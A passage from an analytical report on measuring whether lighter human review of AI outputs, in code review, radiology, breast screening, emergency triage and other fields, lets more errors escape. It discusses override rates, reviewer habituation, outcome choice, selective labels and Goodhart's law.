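These results depend heavily on how the changes are averaged. They pool all changes, so the busiest repositories dominate. When Bodkin and colleagues instead weighted repositories by their number of regular contributors, the gap between AI-written and other changes disappeared, with both at about 78% in June 2026. When they followed only repositories that had been active throughout, the very active accounts had a review rate of 44% in June 2026, not far below their rate in early 2024. Much of the apparent collapse therefore came from changes in which repositories the data included.

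They also report that reviewers wrote about half as many comments per thousand lines of code as in early 2024. For changes without signs of AI, the rate fell from 3.96 to 1.82. But changes also got longer, from an average of about 370 lines in early 2024 to 600 in June 2026, if we divide their totals by the number of reviewed changes. Comments per change therefore fell by a quarter, from about 1.45 to 1.10. Attention probably fell by somewhere between a quarter and a half, because longer changes probably need more comments, but not in exact proportion to their length, especially since the line counts include automatically generated files.

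It is also hard to decide who counts as a reviewer. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined code changes that AI agents had written on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. In mid-2025, over half of the agents' merged changes had no human review. By early 2026 this had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written changes. The share of changes reviewed by a human therefore rose for these agents, while review coverage fell at the software company.

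For 40.1% of the AI agents' code changes, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had told the agent to write it. The comparable figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' changes get more independent review than human-written ones if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. Both choices are defensible, so a log should record who asked the AI for the output as well as who approved it. An analyst can then calculate coverage both ways.

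A coverage figure is weak evidence that the reviewer understood the case, even when everyone agrees on the figure. Bodkin and colleagues, who want independent auditors to question developers about their own code, warn that stable review measures are not evidence of good understanding.

### What reviewers say about their own checking

A log cannot show how thorough a reviewer meant to be, so it is worth asking the reviewers. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational company and analysed 2,590 survey responses from others at the company. About 35% of those who answered the question said that, at least half the time, they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted. 47% said this happened more often than before AI-assisted coding, and 19% said it happened less often. About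 41% felt pressure to review faster at least half the time.

These answers are developers' impressions, and only 9% of those who received the survey gave usable ones. Developers with long queues may have been more likely to reply, or less likely because they were too busy. But the answers fit the records from He and colleagues' company, where approvals without comment accounted for most of the extra load. An organisation could record the same information in its own log by asking reviewers, for a small random sample of cases, whether they had checked as thoroughly as they wanted.

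Automated review was widespread in both companies, but it doesn't seem to have solved the problem of volume. Newman and colleagues found that developers who used AI for reviewing had slightly more trouble keeping up than those who didn't, perhaps because people with long queues are more likely to try it. Most users still thought it made their reviews better and faster. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) reports that open-source maintainers had more work overall after their projects adopted GitHub's AI reviewer. One likely reason is that people submitted more changes, with a marked rise in the first month. A log that records only the minutes saved on each case would not show this extra work.

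### Why a falling override rate is ambiguous

The override rate mixes the AI's error rate *e*, the catch rate *c*, and the rate *f* at which reviewers change correct outputs. Many organisations will look at it first because it is easy to calculate.

**override rate = e·c + (1 − e)·f**

The first term is the errors that reviewers fix, and the second is the correct outputs they change anyway. Suppose the AI is wrong in 4% of cases, reviewers catch 75% of its errors, and they needlessly change 1% of its correct outputs. The override rate is about 4%. Now suppose the rate falls to 2.5%. The invented figures below show two possible reasons.

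| Per 10,000 reviewed cases | Before | AI makes half the errors | Catch rate falls to 39% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI outputs | 400 | 200 | 400 |
| Errors corrected | 300 | 150 | 156 |
| Needless changes | 96 | 98 | 96 |
| **Override rate** | **4.0%** | **2.5%** | **2.5%** |
| **Escaped errors** | **100** | **50** | **244** |

The override rate is the same in both cases, but nearly five times as many errors escape if the catch rate has fallen. Review can also get worse while the override rate stays steady. If the AI's error rate doubled to 8% while the catch rate halved, the override rate would still be about 4%, but escaped errors would rise from 100 to 500.

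This ambiguity appears in real data from *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code on GitHub in 2025. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the share in which they asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and the share they approved rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Inline comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last.

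Yu and colleagues think that reviewers had become used to approving. The better argument for this is that approvals rose with each person's own experience and hardly at all with the calendar date. If the AI had simply improved, people new to reviewing its code should also have approved more as time passed. The researchers also point out that reviewers commented less, and argue that people who had merely learned to trust better code would have kept inspecting it just as closely. That argument isn't convincing, because code with fewer faults gives a careful reviewer less to comment on. The researchers had no measure of code quality, and all the main AI tools received updates during the period. They acknowledge that they cannot rule out a real improvement.

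Splitting the override rate by load can help separate the explanations, because a long queue doesn't make an AI system more accurate. If reviewers override 4% of outputs on quiet days and 2.5% on busy ones, with similar cases and the same version of the AI, their behaviour must have changed. Part of the fall could be harmless, since hurried reviewers may make fewer needless changes. But in the example above, removing all needless changes would only bring the rate down to 3%, so the catch rate must have fallen too. If busy days bring riskier cases, as Bartolucci and Vivo suspect, the true fall in the catch rate would be even larger. To measure the fall, an organisation needs an audit in which other people recheck a sample of cases.

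Yu and colleagues also suggest a second look at long runs of approvals by one reviewer. At an override rate of 4%, even a careful reviewer has a 13% chance of approving 50 cases in a row, so a run of that length is weak evidence of careless review. Among the Danish low-risk examinations, where cancer was very rare, runs of thousands of approvals would be normal.

### Why longer reviews can contain more errors

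In 2023, Ivanovic and colleagues, who also studied busy neuroradiology shifts, reported that radiologists had spent longer on scans they misread than on scans without a known error. They compared 564 misread brain and spine scans with 1,019 scans without a known error, matched by radiologist and type of examination. Radiologists had spent an average of 16.3 minutes on the misread scans and 14.8 minutes on the others. After adjusting for the number of scans in the shift and other factors, the researchers found that longer reading was associated with more errors (odds ratio 1.18).

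Taking longer probably didn't cause the errors. The researchers suggest that complex examinations and interruptions may explain the result, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Study Assesses Contributing Factors to Diagnostic Errors in Neuroradiology*. Two scans of the same type can differ greatly in difficulty, and a hard scan takes longer and is easier to get wrong. The researchers also measured reading time from when the radiologist finished the previous report, so a phone call between two scans counted as reading. The association was modest, and it did not appear on weekends or without the adjustments.

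An analyst who ignored differences in case difficulty could conclude that radiologists should work faster. An organisation needs to compare review times for cases of similar difficulty, such as those with similar AI scores and a similar number of images. It can then check whether reviewers spend less time on such cases when the queue is long.

Elapsed time is an even worse measure of how much review a case received than active time. The reviewers whom Yu and colleagues followed took a median of 3.9 hours to respond to a code change in the first half of their reviews and 13.5 hours in the second half. The changes probably spent longer waiting rather than receiving more thorough review, since the reviewers were also writing fewer comments.

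Very short review times are easier to interpret. Doctors at one American insurer reportedly spent a few seconds on each denial, which is too short to read a patient's file.

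## Choosing outcomes that reveal missed errors

A review log shows which cases got a light review, but it can't show whether anyone came to harm. For that, an organisation has to follow what happened afterwards. Hospitals, welfare agencies and software companies already collect many outcomes that might serve, but missed errors affect most of them only weakly. Four questions help in choosing between them:

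- Would an escaped error change the outcome?
- How soon would the change appear?
- Who appears in the records?
- What else moves the outcome?

Corrections to radiology reports show that an outcome can reveal errors quickly and still miss harm from reduced review. *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* (Dean, Qadi and colleagues, 2026) examined 993 scans that trainee radiologists in Nottingham had read overnight. Consultants reread each scan the next morning and disagreed with 144 of the reports (14.5%), so a trainee's error shows up within hours. But if the hospital saved time by dropping the morning reread, it would record no corrections, however many errors the trainees made. Corrections can only reveal harm from lighter review if someone rereads the lightly reviewed scans as thoroughly as the others.

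Corrections also depend on who makes them and what they choose to correct. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* (2025) covers 8,338 emergency reports by 14 radiologists. Their colleagues corrected 25% of the daytime reports and 22% of the night-time ones, but the rates for individual radiologists ranged from below 4% to above 60%. At night, radiologists with over ten years of experience had their reports corrected more often than those with three years, which suggests that corrections don't measure only skill.

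The table answers the four questions for twelve outcomes.

| Outcome | Would an escaped error change it? | How soon? | Who or what appears in the records? | What else moves it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected radiology reports | Yes, if a second person rereads the scan | Hours to days | Only scans that someone rereads | How strict the second reader is |
| Interval cancers | Yes, if the cancer comes to light before the next screen | Months to three years | Screened women with a diagnosed cancer | New tumours, time between screens, extra tests |
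| Stage at diagnosis | Only if the tumour advances during the delay | Months to years | People with a diagnosed cancer | Tumour type, how many early cancers screening finds |
| Patients triaged too low | Yes | Hours to days | Patients whose later care shows how ill they were | The definition, how hard a hospital searches |
| Unplanned return within 72 hours | Sometimes | Up to three days | Patients who come back, often only to the same hospital | Illness that worsens anyway, worry |
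| Transfer to intensive care | Sometimes | Hours to days | Patients in hospital | Free beds, illness that worsens anyway |
| Death within 30 days | Seldom | Up to 30 days | Nearly everyone, if the hospital has access to death records | Age, severity of illness, crowding |
| Injury after a closed child-protection referral | Yes, if the child needed protection | Days to years | Children whose injuries someone notices and reports | Changes in the family, how closely others watch it |
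| Fraud losses reported weeks later | Yes | Weeks to months | Victims who notice and report a loss | New kinds of fraud, number of payments |
| Wrongly raised debts | Yes | Weeks to years | People who dispute a debt, or whose case someone rechecks | How easy it is to dispute a debt |
| Software incidents and security flaws | Sometimes | Minutes to years | Faults that someone notices | Amount of new code, how hard people look |
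| Wrongly removed or retained content found by random sampling | Yes | Days | Any post that the sample could include | Changes in the rules, disagreement between raters |

### Emergency and hospital care

The error that most directly concerns triage is giving a sick patient too low a priority. *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2025) studied 5,929 patients with a heart attack, a torn aorta or bleeding around the brain at 21 Californian emergency departments. Nurses triaged them without AI. The researchers later judged each decision with an algorithm based on which treatments the patient needed and how soon. By this standard, nurses had given 36.7% of the patients too low a priority.

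The nurses still recognized that many of these 2,175 patients were seriously ill, and gave at least 939 of them the second-highest of five priorities. The consequences also depended on the illness. Among patients with a torn aorta, those triaged too low waited 46 minutes for doctors to order a chest scan, compared with 37 minutes for the others, and spent about an hour longer in the department. Among patients with a heart attack, the extra delay was under a minute, probably because these hospitals quickly record the heart's rhythm in anyone who might be having one.

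The study also leaves out the patients who may have fared worst, because it includes people only if the emergency department diagnosed one of the three conditions. If a nurse gave low priority to a patient with bleeding around the brain, and a doctor then diagnosed migraine and sent the patient home, that patient would not be among the 5,929.

A hospital that looks harder for under-triaged patients will find more of them. In *The Norwegian national trauma registry* (2025), 24.0% of severely injured patients were not met by a trauma team on arrival, but the registry shows this result only for hospitals that systematically searched for such cases. Rates also depend on how under-triage is defined. A review of AI triage, *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (2026), found rates from 2% to 17.2%, and the lowest may reflect a definition that counts only harmful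 cases. None of the reviewed studies reported a serious adverse event caused by AI triage. This is reassuring, but the three studies that give a rate of under-triage covered between 126 and 877 assessments, too few to rule out rare harm.

Hospitals often track how many patients return within 72 hours because these returns are easy to count. According to *Factors associated with overall and high-risk return visits to the emergency department* (2025), 5–10% of emergency patients return within three days, but only about 5–10% of those returns are directly linked to their earlier care. Out of 10,000 patients, 500 to 1,000 would return, including 25 to 100 whose return was linked to their earlier care. If lighter review doubled the number of linked returns, total returns would rise by only 5–10%, and a bad week for flu might cause a similar rise. Return rates are also a poor way to compare hospitals.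 *Comparing Pediatric 72-Hour Emergency Department Returns* (2025) reports that children came back more often after visiting specialist children's emergency departments than general ones, but the researchers could not tell whether patients, hospital systems or quality of care explained the difference.

A narrow count of return visits works better than a broad one for finding missed errors. *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* (2025) counts patients whom an emergency department sent home within the nine days before an emergency admission. Because the data come from insurance claims, the count includes patients who went to a different hospital the second time. These cases are only potential errors, since claims don't show what the first doctor could have known.

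Researchers can narrow the definition of a transfer to intensive care in the same way. *Early prediction of unplanned critical care transfers in children* (2026) counts a transfer only if, within 12 hours, the child died or needed help with breathing or drugs to support the circulation. This excludes precautionary transfers. The measure also includes children who died on the ward without being transferred, whom a count of transfers alone would miss. A shortage of beds can distort even this measure, because a full intensive care unit accepts fewer patients however ill they are.

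A transfer doesn't prove that the first decision was wrong. In *Initial Ward Admission Followed by Early Respiratory Intermediate Care Transfer* (2026), patients who went to an ordinary ward and moved to a respiratory care unit within 48 hours died more often than those who went directly to the unit. The researchers warn against concluding that the ward was the wrong place for any particular patient, because people can get worse after a sound decision. In *What's in a Number* (2026), reviewers examined cases of nursing home residents who had gone to hospital and concluded that poor care had contributed in only 13–15% of them.

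Death within 30 days is hard to dispute, and few deaths go unrecorded. Errors involving very sick people can also raise the death rate. In *Right patient to the right place* (2025), 20% of trauma patients triaged too low died in hospital, compared with 13% of similar patients triaged correctly. But planned light review mostly covers low-risk cases, in which few people die, nearly all from unrelated causes. Deaths are therefore worth monitoring as a warning of disaster, but they would rarely reveal a moderate rise in missed errors.

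### Decisions outside medicine

Outside medicine, organisations often learn of an error only if someone complains or finds it by chance. When a child-protection agency closes a referral, it may learn of a later injury only if a doctor, teacher or police officer reports it. Closing more referrals also means social workers visit fewer families, so the agency could record fewer injuries even as more children are hurt. Hospital records for all referred children would be a fairer source, because doctors treat a broken arm whether or not the agency kept the case open.

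If customers take weeks to notice a fraudulent payment, a bank's most recent month looks safer than it was. The bank should count losses by the date of the payment and give every month the same time for reports to arrive. A software company can similarly trace each incident to the code change that caused it and look up how much review that change received. Security flaws are harder to count because they can go unnoticed for years.

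A wrongly raised debt looks like any other debt in an agency's records until somebody challenges it. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, the burden of challenging debts fell largely on welfare recipients. Successful appeals reveal some of these errors, but only among people who appeal.

If a social media company randomly samples 1,000 removed posts and 1,000 retained ones, and raters judge each without seeing the original decision, the company's chance of finding an error no longer depends on whether the user complained. A welfare agency could use the same method for debts. The raters will make some mistakes, and rating the sample takes reviewers away from the queue.

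### Which interval cancers are missed errors

Interval cancers are a strong outcome for breast screening because doctors diagnose them and cancer registries record them regardless of how many people read the original mammogram. However, many of these tumours appeared or became visible only after the screen. To find out which ones a reader could have caught, radiologists compare the screening images with images from the time of diagnosis.

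Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, describe such a review in Norway. Tomosynthesis is a form of mammography that shows the breast in thin slices. Three radiologists examined 46 interval cancers together, knowing where each cancer had turned out to be, and sorted them into four classes:

- *False negative* (8 cancers, 17%): the screening images had an obvious finding at the site of the cancer.
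- *Minimal sign, significant* (10 cancers, 22%): there was a subtle finding that would not necessarily justify calling the woman back.
- *Minimal sign, non-specific* (9 cancers, 20%): there was a vague finding that gave no reason to call her back.
- *True negative* (19 cancers, 41%): there was nothing at the site that justified calling her back.

Two radiologists had independently read every one of these examinations, so the eight false negatives are errors that full review missed. When the researchers later ran an AI system on the images, seven of the eight received the highest possible score. Only one of the 19 cancers with low AI scores was a false negative. That is mildly encouraging for giving low-scoring examinations a single reader, because most interval cancers in that group would have been hard for anyone to see. But it doesn't show how many low-scoring cancers the second reader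 caught at screening, which single reading might miss.

Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, found a higher share in Switzerland. Their radiologists saw signs that warranted further tests in 37 of 119 interval cancers (31%). But the original programme had already noticed a problem in 15 of those 37 women and done further tests, including some biopsies, which wrongly cleared them. In only 14 of the 119 cases (12%), the reviewers wanted further tests and the original readers had not discussed the case at a consensus meeting. A change from two readers to one would mainly affect these errors.

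The Swiss reviewers also had no images from the time of diagnosis, so they couldn't check whether a suspicious spot was where the cancer later appeared. This may matter a great deal, because *Radiological review of interval cancers in Stockholm* (McCann, 1999) reports that one group reviewing Swedish films picked the wrong area or the wrong breast almost as often as the right area.

England's share is much lower. According to the national guidance, *Breast screening* (2024), about 80% of interval cancers were not visible on the previous mammogram. Most readers would have missed another 13%, and most would have caught the remaining 7%. But a case belongs in the worst class only if the cancer was obvious and every reviewer would have called the patient back. A single doubt moves it to the middle class. The hospital must also record a safety incident and tell the patient about any case in the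 worst class, which might make reviewers reluctant to use it. An earlier government page, *Interval cancers explained in the NHS Breast Screening Programme* (2020), mentions a national survey in which screening units differed in how they classified cases. We therefore can't use the English, Norwegian and Swiss percentages to determine which country's radiologists miss least.

### How hindsight changes the answer

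A reviewer who knows that a woman has cancer will look harder and find more signs of it. In *Influence of review design on percentages of missed interval breast cancers* (2005), six Norwegian radiologists reviewed the same 231 interval cancers under several sets of rules.

| How the radiologists reviewed the 231 cancers | Classed as missed |
|---|---|
| Alone, knowing the diagnosis | 83 (35.9%) |
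| By consensus, knowing the diagnosis | 78 (33.8%) |
| Alone, with cancers mixed among normal examinations | 46 (19.9%) |
| At least four radiologists had to call it "probably malignant" or worse | 3 (1.3%) |

The programme had missed either 3 or 83 cancers, depending on the rule. The Stockholm study found the same effect. Its reviewers classed 12–15% of interval cancers as missed when the films were mixed with others, and 25–27% when they knew every film came from a woman with cancer.

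Readers change their minds about their own work too. Godden, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Screening mammographic interval cancer review*, looked at 85 instances in which a reader reviewed a mammogram they had originally passed. In 53 of them, the reader now wanted to call the woman back. A high figure was likely because the researchers included only cancers that reviewers had classed as visible.

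Mixing in normal examinations helps only if the researchers also report how the reviewers scored them. In *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening* (Moshina, Gräwingholt and colleagues, 2024), five radiologists reviewed examinations without knowing the outcome. At least two of them marked the site of the later cancer as "probably benign" or more suspicious in 42.9% of examinations from women whose cancer was detected at the next screening round. But at least two also gave such a score to 47.8% of examinations from women who stayed free of cancer. The comparison is slightly unfair because a mark anywhere on a healthy breast counted. Still, a rule that flags nearly half of healthy women is far too loose for identifying missed cancers.

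Reviewers in England limit hindsight bias by reading the images in a set order. At least two people independently read the old mammogram and write down anything suspicious before they see the images from the time of diagnosis. They then check whether what they marked matches the site of the cancer. An organisation that wants to compare light with full review should also hide from its reviewers which kind of review each case received. The reviewers may still be too harsh, but they will be equally harsh on both groups, so the comparison can be fair even if the percentage of missed errors is too high in each group.

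### What the interval cancer count misses

Most interval cancers are not missed errors, so the total rises only slightly when reading gets worse. At England's rate of about 3 per 1,000 women, 100,000 screened women would have 300 interval cancers, of which about 21 would be clear misses. If lighter review doubled the clear misses, the total would rise only to 321.

Counts of interval cancers also leave out many missed cancers, because these cause no symptoms before the next screen finds them. The 2024 Norwegian study found one clear miss among 19 interval cancers, but 17 among the 91 cancers found at the next round. These are small numbers from one trial, and a cancer that causes no symptoms for two years may do less harm than one that causes a lump after six months. To count misses, a programme should still review both groups, as researchers in the Netherlands did in *Frequency and survival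 of delayed breast cancer diagnosis* (2025).

More testing can raise the number of interval cancers found, even if the reading of mammograms doesn't change. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 interval cancers at an American clinic, nine of them found by extra MRI scans of high-risk women. Without those scans, the clinic might have found some of the nine at the next mammogram and reported fewer interval cancers. *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* (Houssami and Hunter, 2017) lists other influences on the interval cancer rate, such as the time between screens, the background rate of breast cancer and how completely registries record cancers. It recommends using this rate to follow one programme over time, since differences between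 countries are hard to interpret.

The timing of an interval cancer is a partial clue to whether it was missed at screening. In a Dutch review that Houssami and Hunter describe, radiologists classed 31% of interval cancers from the first year after screening as missed, compared with 19% from the second. In the 2026 Norwegian review, 17 of the 19 true negatives appeared in the second year. First-year cancers might therefore give an earlier and somewhat clearer signal of missed cancers. The Swiss data give little support for this, however, since 41% of the potentially missed cancers appeared in the first year, compared with 35% of the rest.

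Stage at diagnosis measures how serious a delay was, but it doesn't identify the missed cancers either. In the Swiss review, 24% of the potentially missed cancers and 21% of the others had reached stage III or IV, a difference that could easily be chance. Hovda's *True and missed interval cancer* likewise found no difference between missed and true interval cancers under the microscope. A programme should count advanced cancers per 1,000 women screened rather than as a share of all cancers, because the share falls whenever screening finds more small tumours, even if just as many women have advanced disease.

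### Weighting errors by severity

A simple count treats a misspelt report and a missed brain haemorrhage as equal. Severity weighting gives each error points according to how serious it is, then adds them up. Dean and colleagues used three grades. A minor error would not have changed the patient's immediate treatment. A significant error could have changed it but was unlikely to cause lasting harm. A major error was a missed critical finding that might affect the patient's long-term health.

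The first column below shows their results, and the second shows an invented later period with the same number of scans.

| | Nottingham | Invented later period |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors | 88 | 60 |
| Significant errors | 38 | 30 |
| Major errors | 18 | 30 |
| **All errors** | **144** | **120** |
| **Score with 1, 2 and 3 points** | **218** | **210** |
| **Score with 0, 1 and 10 points** | **218** | **330** |

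The number of errors falls by 17%. With mild weights the score hardly changes, but if a major error counts ten times as much as a significant one, the score rises by half. The weights express how much worse one harm is than another, which no statistical method can determine. People affected by the errors, such as patients or benefit recipients, should have a say in choosing the weights. The organisation should also publish the unweighted counts so that readers who disagree can apply their own weights.

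These grades describe what could have happened. When Dean and colleagues checked the patients' records two years later, they found no documented harm, even from the 18 major errors, probably because consultants had corrected the reports the next morning. The same 18 errors could have done much more damage in a hospital without that review.

Some outcome measures already account for severity. The 2025 study of potential diagnostic errors used one of these, healthy days at home, alongside deaths. This measure starts with the 30 days after admission and subtracts the days a patient spends in hospital, in aftercare or dead. Someone who goes home well after eight days scores 22, and someone who dies in hospital scores 0. No panel has to choose the points, but a day in hospital counts the same as a day lost to death. For interval cancers, *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer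 rate in mammography screening?* (2021) separately counts women who died or whose cancer had spread to other organs.

### Reporting missed errors beside waiting

An organisation should publish the harm from missed errors and the harm from waiting separately. In the invented example at the start, a manager who saw only the net increase of 7 harms might think little had changed, although lighter review had harmed 42 people and spared 35 others. The remedies also differ, because a programme can reduce missed errors by moving the cut-off for light review but may need more staff to shorten waits.

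Deaths within 30 days combine both kinds of harm, because a patient can die after a wrong decision or while waiting for a right one. Özkaya and Yurdakul, in *Impact of emergency department-to-intensive care unit transfer time on in-hospital mortality*, found that patients at one hospital who waited longer to move from the emergency department to intensive care were more likely to die, even after adjusting for how ill they were. The study can't show that the wait caused the deaths. But if lighter review shortened such waits while missing more errors, total deaths might not change.

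Some harms could be counted as both errors and queueing harms. For example, when a triage system ranks a sick patient too low, the error harms her by making her wait. The organisation needs a rule to avoid counting such cases twice. The simplest is to count the wait as an error if a correct ranking would have spared her from it, and as a queueing harm if she would have waited anyway.

Average waiting time is not enough for the second figure, because it can fall when more cases skip human review, as it did at the software company that doubled its output. The figure should therefore show waits separately by type of review and by risk, and include people who gave up before anyone saw them.

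### Fixing the main outcome in advance

An organisation that measures twelve outcomes can nearly always find one that supports what it has already decided. Suppose lighter review changes nothing, and an analyst tests all twelve outcomes at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. If the outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one would falsely show harm or improvement would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Real outcomes overlap, so the chance would be lower, but still well above 5%.

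The remedy is to choose and define one main outcome before anyone looks at the data, and to treat the others as supporting evidence. With the 231 Norwegian cancers, an analyst who could choose the review rule afterwards could report almost any number of missed cancers between 3 and 83. The written plan should state who is included, how long they are followed, who judges the cases and what weights are used.

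A good main outcome is serious enough to matter, and people record it the same way after light and full review. For breast screening, this suggests using all interval cancers per 1,000 women screened, with missed cancers as a second outcome. Counting only missed cancers would give a stronger signal, but the main result would then depend on reviewers' judgement. An emergency department could count patients it sent home who needed emergency admission to any hospital within nine days. For debts and content moderation, the error rate in a random sample is probably best, because it doesn't depend on who complains.

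## Why early indicators can miss delayed and rare harm

Data on the outcomes that best reveal missed errors, such as interval cancers, take years to collect. Organisations usually want to know within a few months whether lighter review is safe, so they look at early indicators such as detection rates, corrections and complaints. These are only proxies for harm, and they can look reassuring while the number of people harmed is rising.

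### Harm that surfaces late

Suppose lighter review causes 40 extra harms in a group of cases, on top of 300 that would have happened under full review anyway. Half of all harms surface within 18 months of the decision. If the same fraction of the remaining harms surfaces each month, the share that has surfaced after *t* months is:

**1 − 2^(−t/18)**

| Months since the decision | Share surfaced | Of the 300 usual harms | Of the 40 extra harms | Typical chance variation |
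|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11% | 33 | 4 | ±6 |
| 12 | 37% | 111 | 15 | ±11 |
| 18 | 50% | 150 | 20 | ±12 |
| 36 | 75% | 225 | 30 | ±15 |

The last column shows how much the number of usual harms tends to vary by luck, which is roughly the square root of that number. After three months, the organisation would expect 37 harms instead of 33, and luck alone could easily produce that difference. Even after three years, the extra harms are only twice the typical variation.

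A new scheme would look even safer than it does in the table, because the table assumes that reviewers decided every case on the same day. If lighter review causes 40 extra harms in each year's cases, only about 10 come from cases decided in the first three months. At the end of those months, the average case is six weeks old, and we would expect only 0.6 extra harms to have surfaced.

The formula is also optimistic for illnesses that cause no symptoms at first, because hardly any of the harm would appear in the early months. In the Swedish MASAI trial of AI in breast screening, detection rates were available well before interval cancer results.

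### Cases that nobody checks again

Organisations often learn the correct answer only for some cases, and their own decisions determine which ones. Suppose a hospital does further tests on patients whose scans a radiologist flags, and never follows up the others. It examines 10,000 scans under full review and another 10,000 under light review. In each group, 100 people have cancer.

| | Full review | Light review |
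|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged and confirmed | 80 | 60 |
| Cancers missed and never followed up | 20 | 40 |
| True sensitivity | 80% | 60% |
| **Sensitivity in the hospital's records** | **80 of 80 (100%)** | **60 of 60 (100%)** |
| **Cancer rate in the hospital's records** | **0.8%** | **0.6%** |

The number of missed cancers has doubled, but sensitivity still looks perfect because the hospital knows only about the cancers it found. It might conclude that its patients have become healthier. The flat revert rate at the software company that doubled its output could have a similar cause.

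Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) explains it with bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge can release someone on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or demand cash bail. If the judge demands cash, nobody can observe how that person would have behaved on a signature bond or count how often cash bail was unnecessary.

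Random assignment gets around part of this problem. Ben-Michael and colleagues showed judges an algorithm's recommendation in a randomly chosen set of hearings, so the hearings with and without a recommendation should include about the same proportion of people who would behave well on a signature bond. Any of these people who didn't get a signature bond faced cash bail unnecessarily. If one of two equally large groups has 20 more people who got a signature bond and behaved well, it must have about 20 fewer who faced cash bail unnecessarily, although the total number who did remains unknown in both groups. Using this reasoning, they found that the recommendations did not significantly improve judges' accuracy.

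The hospital could reason the same way if it randomly assigned scans to full or light review. Both groups would start with about the same number of cancers, so 20 fewer confirmed cancers under light review would suggest about 20 more missed ones. In groups this small, a gap of 20 could still be due to chance. If the hospital instead compared one year with the next, it could not tell whether a drop in confirmed cancers came from missed cancers or healthier patients.

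### Averages that hide the worst hours

Suppose reviewers normally miss an error in 1% of cases, but miss errors three times as often at peak load, when a tenth of cases arrive. In 100,000 cases, they miss errors in 900 cases at normal times and 300 at peak load, so the overall rate rises from 1% to 1.2%. A manager could easily dismiss this 20% relative increase, but the 200 extra misses all fall on the 10,000 people whose cases arrived at peak load. If those cases come mainly from one hospital or one group of patients, that group bears most of the extra harm.

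An unrelated improvement can hide even this small increase. If a new version of the AI reduces misses by a sixth at all hours, the overall rate returns to 1%, while the rate at peak load is still 2.5%.

### Finding more disease without preventing harm

Hospitals often use detection rates as early indicators because they can calculate them within weeks. However, some of the disease that a more sensitive system finds would never have hurt anyone. Suppose full review by two readers finds 700 cancers per 100,000 women. A new arrangement of AI with lighter human review finds 90 additional tumours that would never have caused symptoms, but misses 30 dangerous ones that the two readers would have found. The detection rate rises by 9%, to 760 per 100,000, even though 30 women have a dangerous cancer missed and 90 may have treatment they don't need.

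Researchers have the same worry about colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called polyps. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* (2026) reports that AI assistance is associated with a 39% increase in the removal of hyperplastic polyps, and that removing them may cost money and worry patients without preventing cancer. *The Role of Computational Models in the Detection of Colorectal Carcinoma* (2026) says that nobody has yet confirmed that AI-assisted detection reduces deaths.

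One partial remedy is to count only findings that are more likely to matter. In a Norwegian trial described in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. They chose this measure mainly because it is easy to collect and needs no laboratory result, but it also helps test the common criticism that AI only finds more tiny polyps with little potential to become cancer.

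### Measures that become targets

The Norwegian doctors estimated the size of each polyp by eye, comparing it with an instrument in the bowel. That is reasonable in a trial but would be risky if a hospital paid doctors according to the result. Suppose doctors find a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 30% of patients, and in another 6% the largest polyp is just too small to count. Once a bonus depends on the measure, they round up half of the borderline polyps. If more hurried examinations then reduce true detection to 28%, the hospital still reports 31%, slightly more than the original 30%.

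When people are rewarded for improving a measure, it stops being a good guide to quality, an effect often called Goodhart's law. This can happen without anyone cheating. Reviewers with a daily quota may do the easy cases first, and a manager with a waiting-time target may move staff away from unmeasured work.

Drug regulation in the United States is a historical example of deadline pressure without AI. In 1992, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gained the power to charge drug companies substantial fees in exchange for quicker decisions. It eventually promised to decide 90% of new drug applications within ten months. The share of decisions made on time is easy to measure, but it doesn't show how carefully the agency reviewed each drug, and safety problems may take years to emerge.

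In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter and colleagues compared drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if it later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label. They originally found such problems in 14% of the drugs approved just before a deadline and 3% of the others.

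The FDA objected that the data contained mistakes. Carpenter conceded that his team had left out four or five black box warnings but said the FDA had missed many too, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. His corrected figures were 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others, so the relative risk fell from nearly five to three.

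A gap that large would rarely arise by chance, but it depends on only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. If the researchers had put four of the 13 in the wrong group, the true rates would be about 11% and 7%. The drugs themselves may also explain the difference. A drug with worrying trial results probably takes longer to review, so the FDA is more likely to decide on it close to the deadline, and it could cause more problems later even if nobody hurried.

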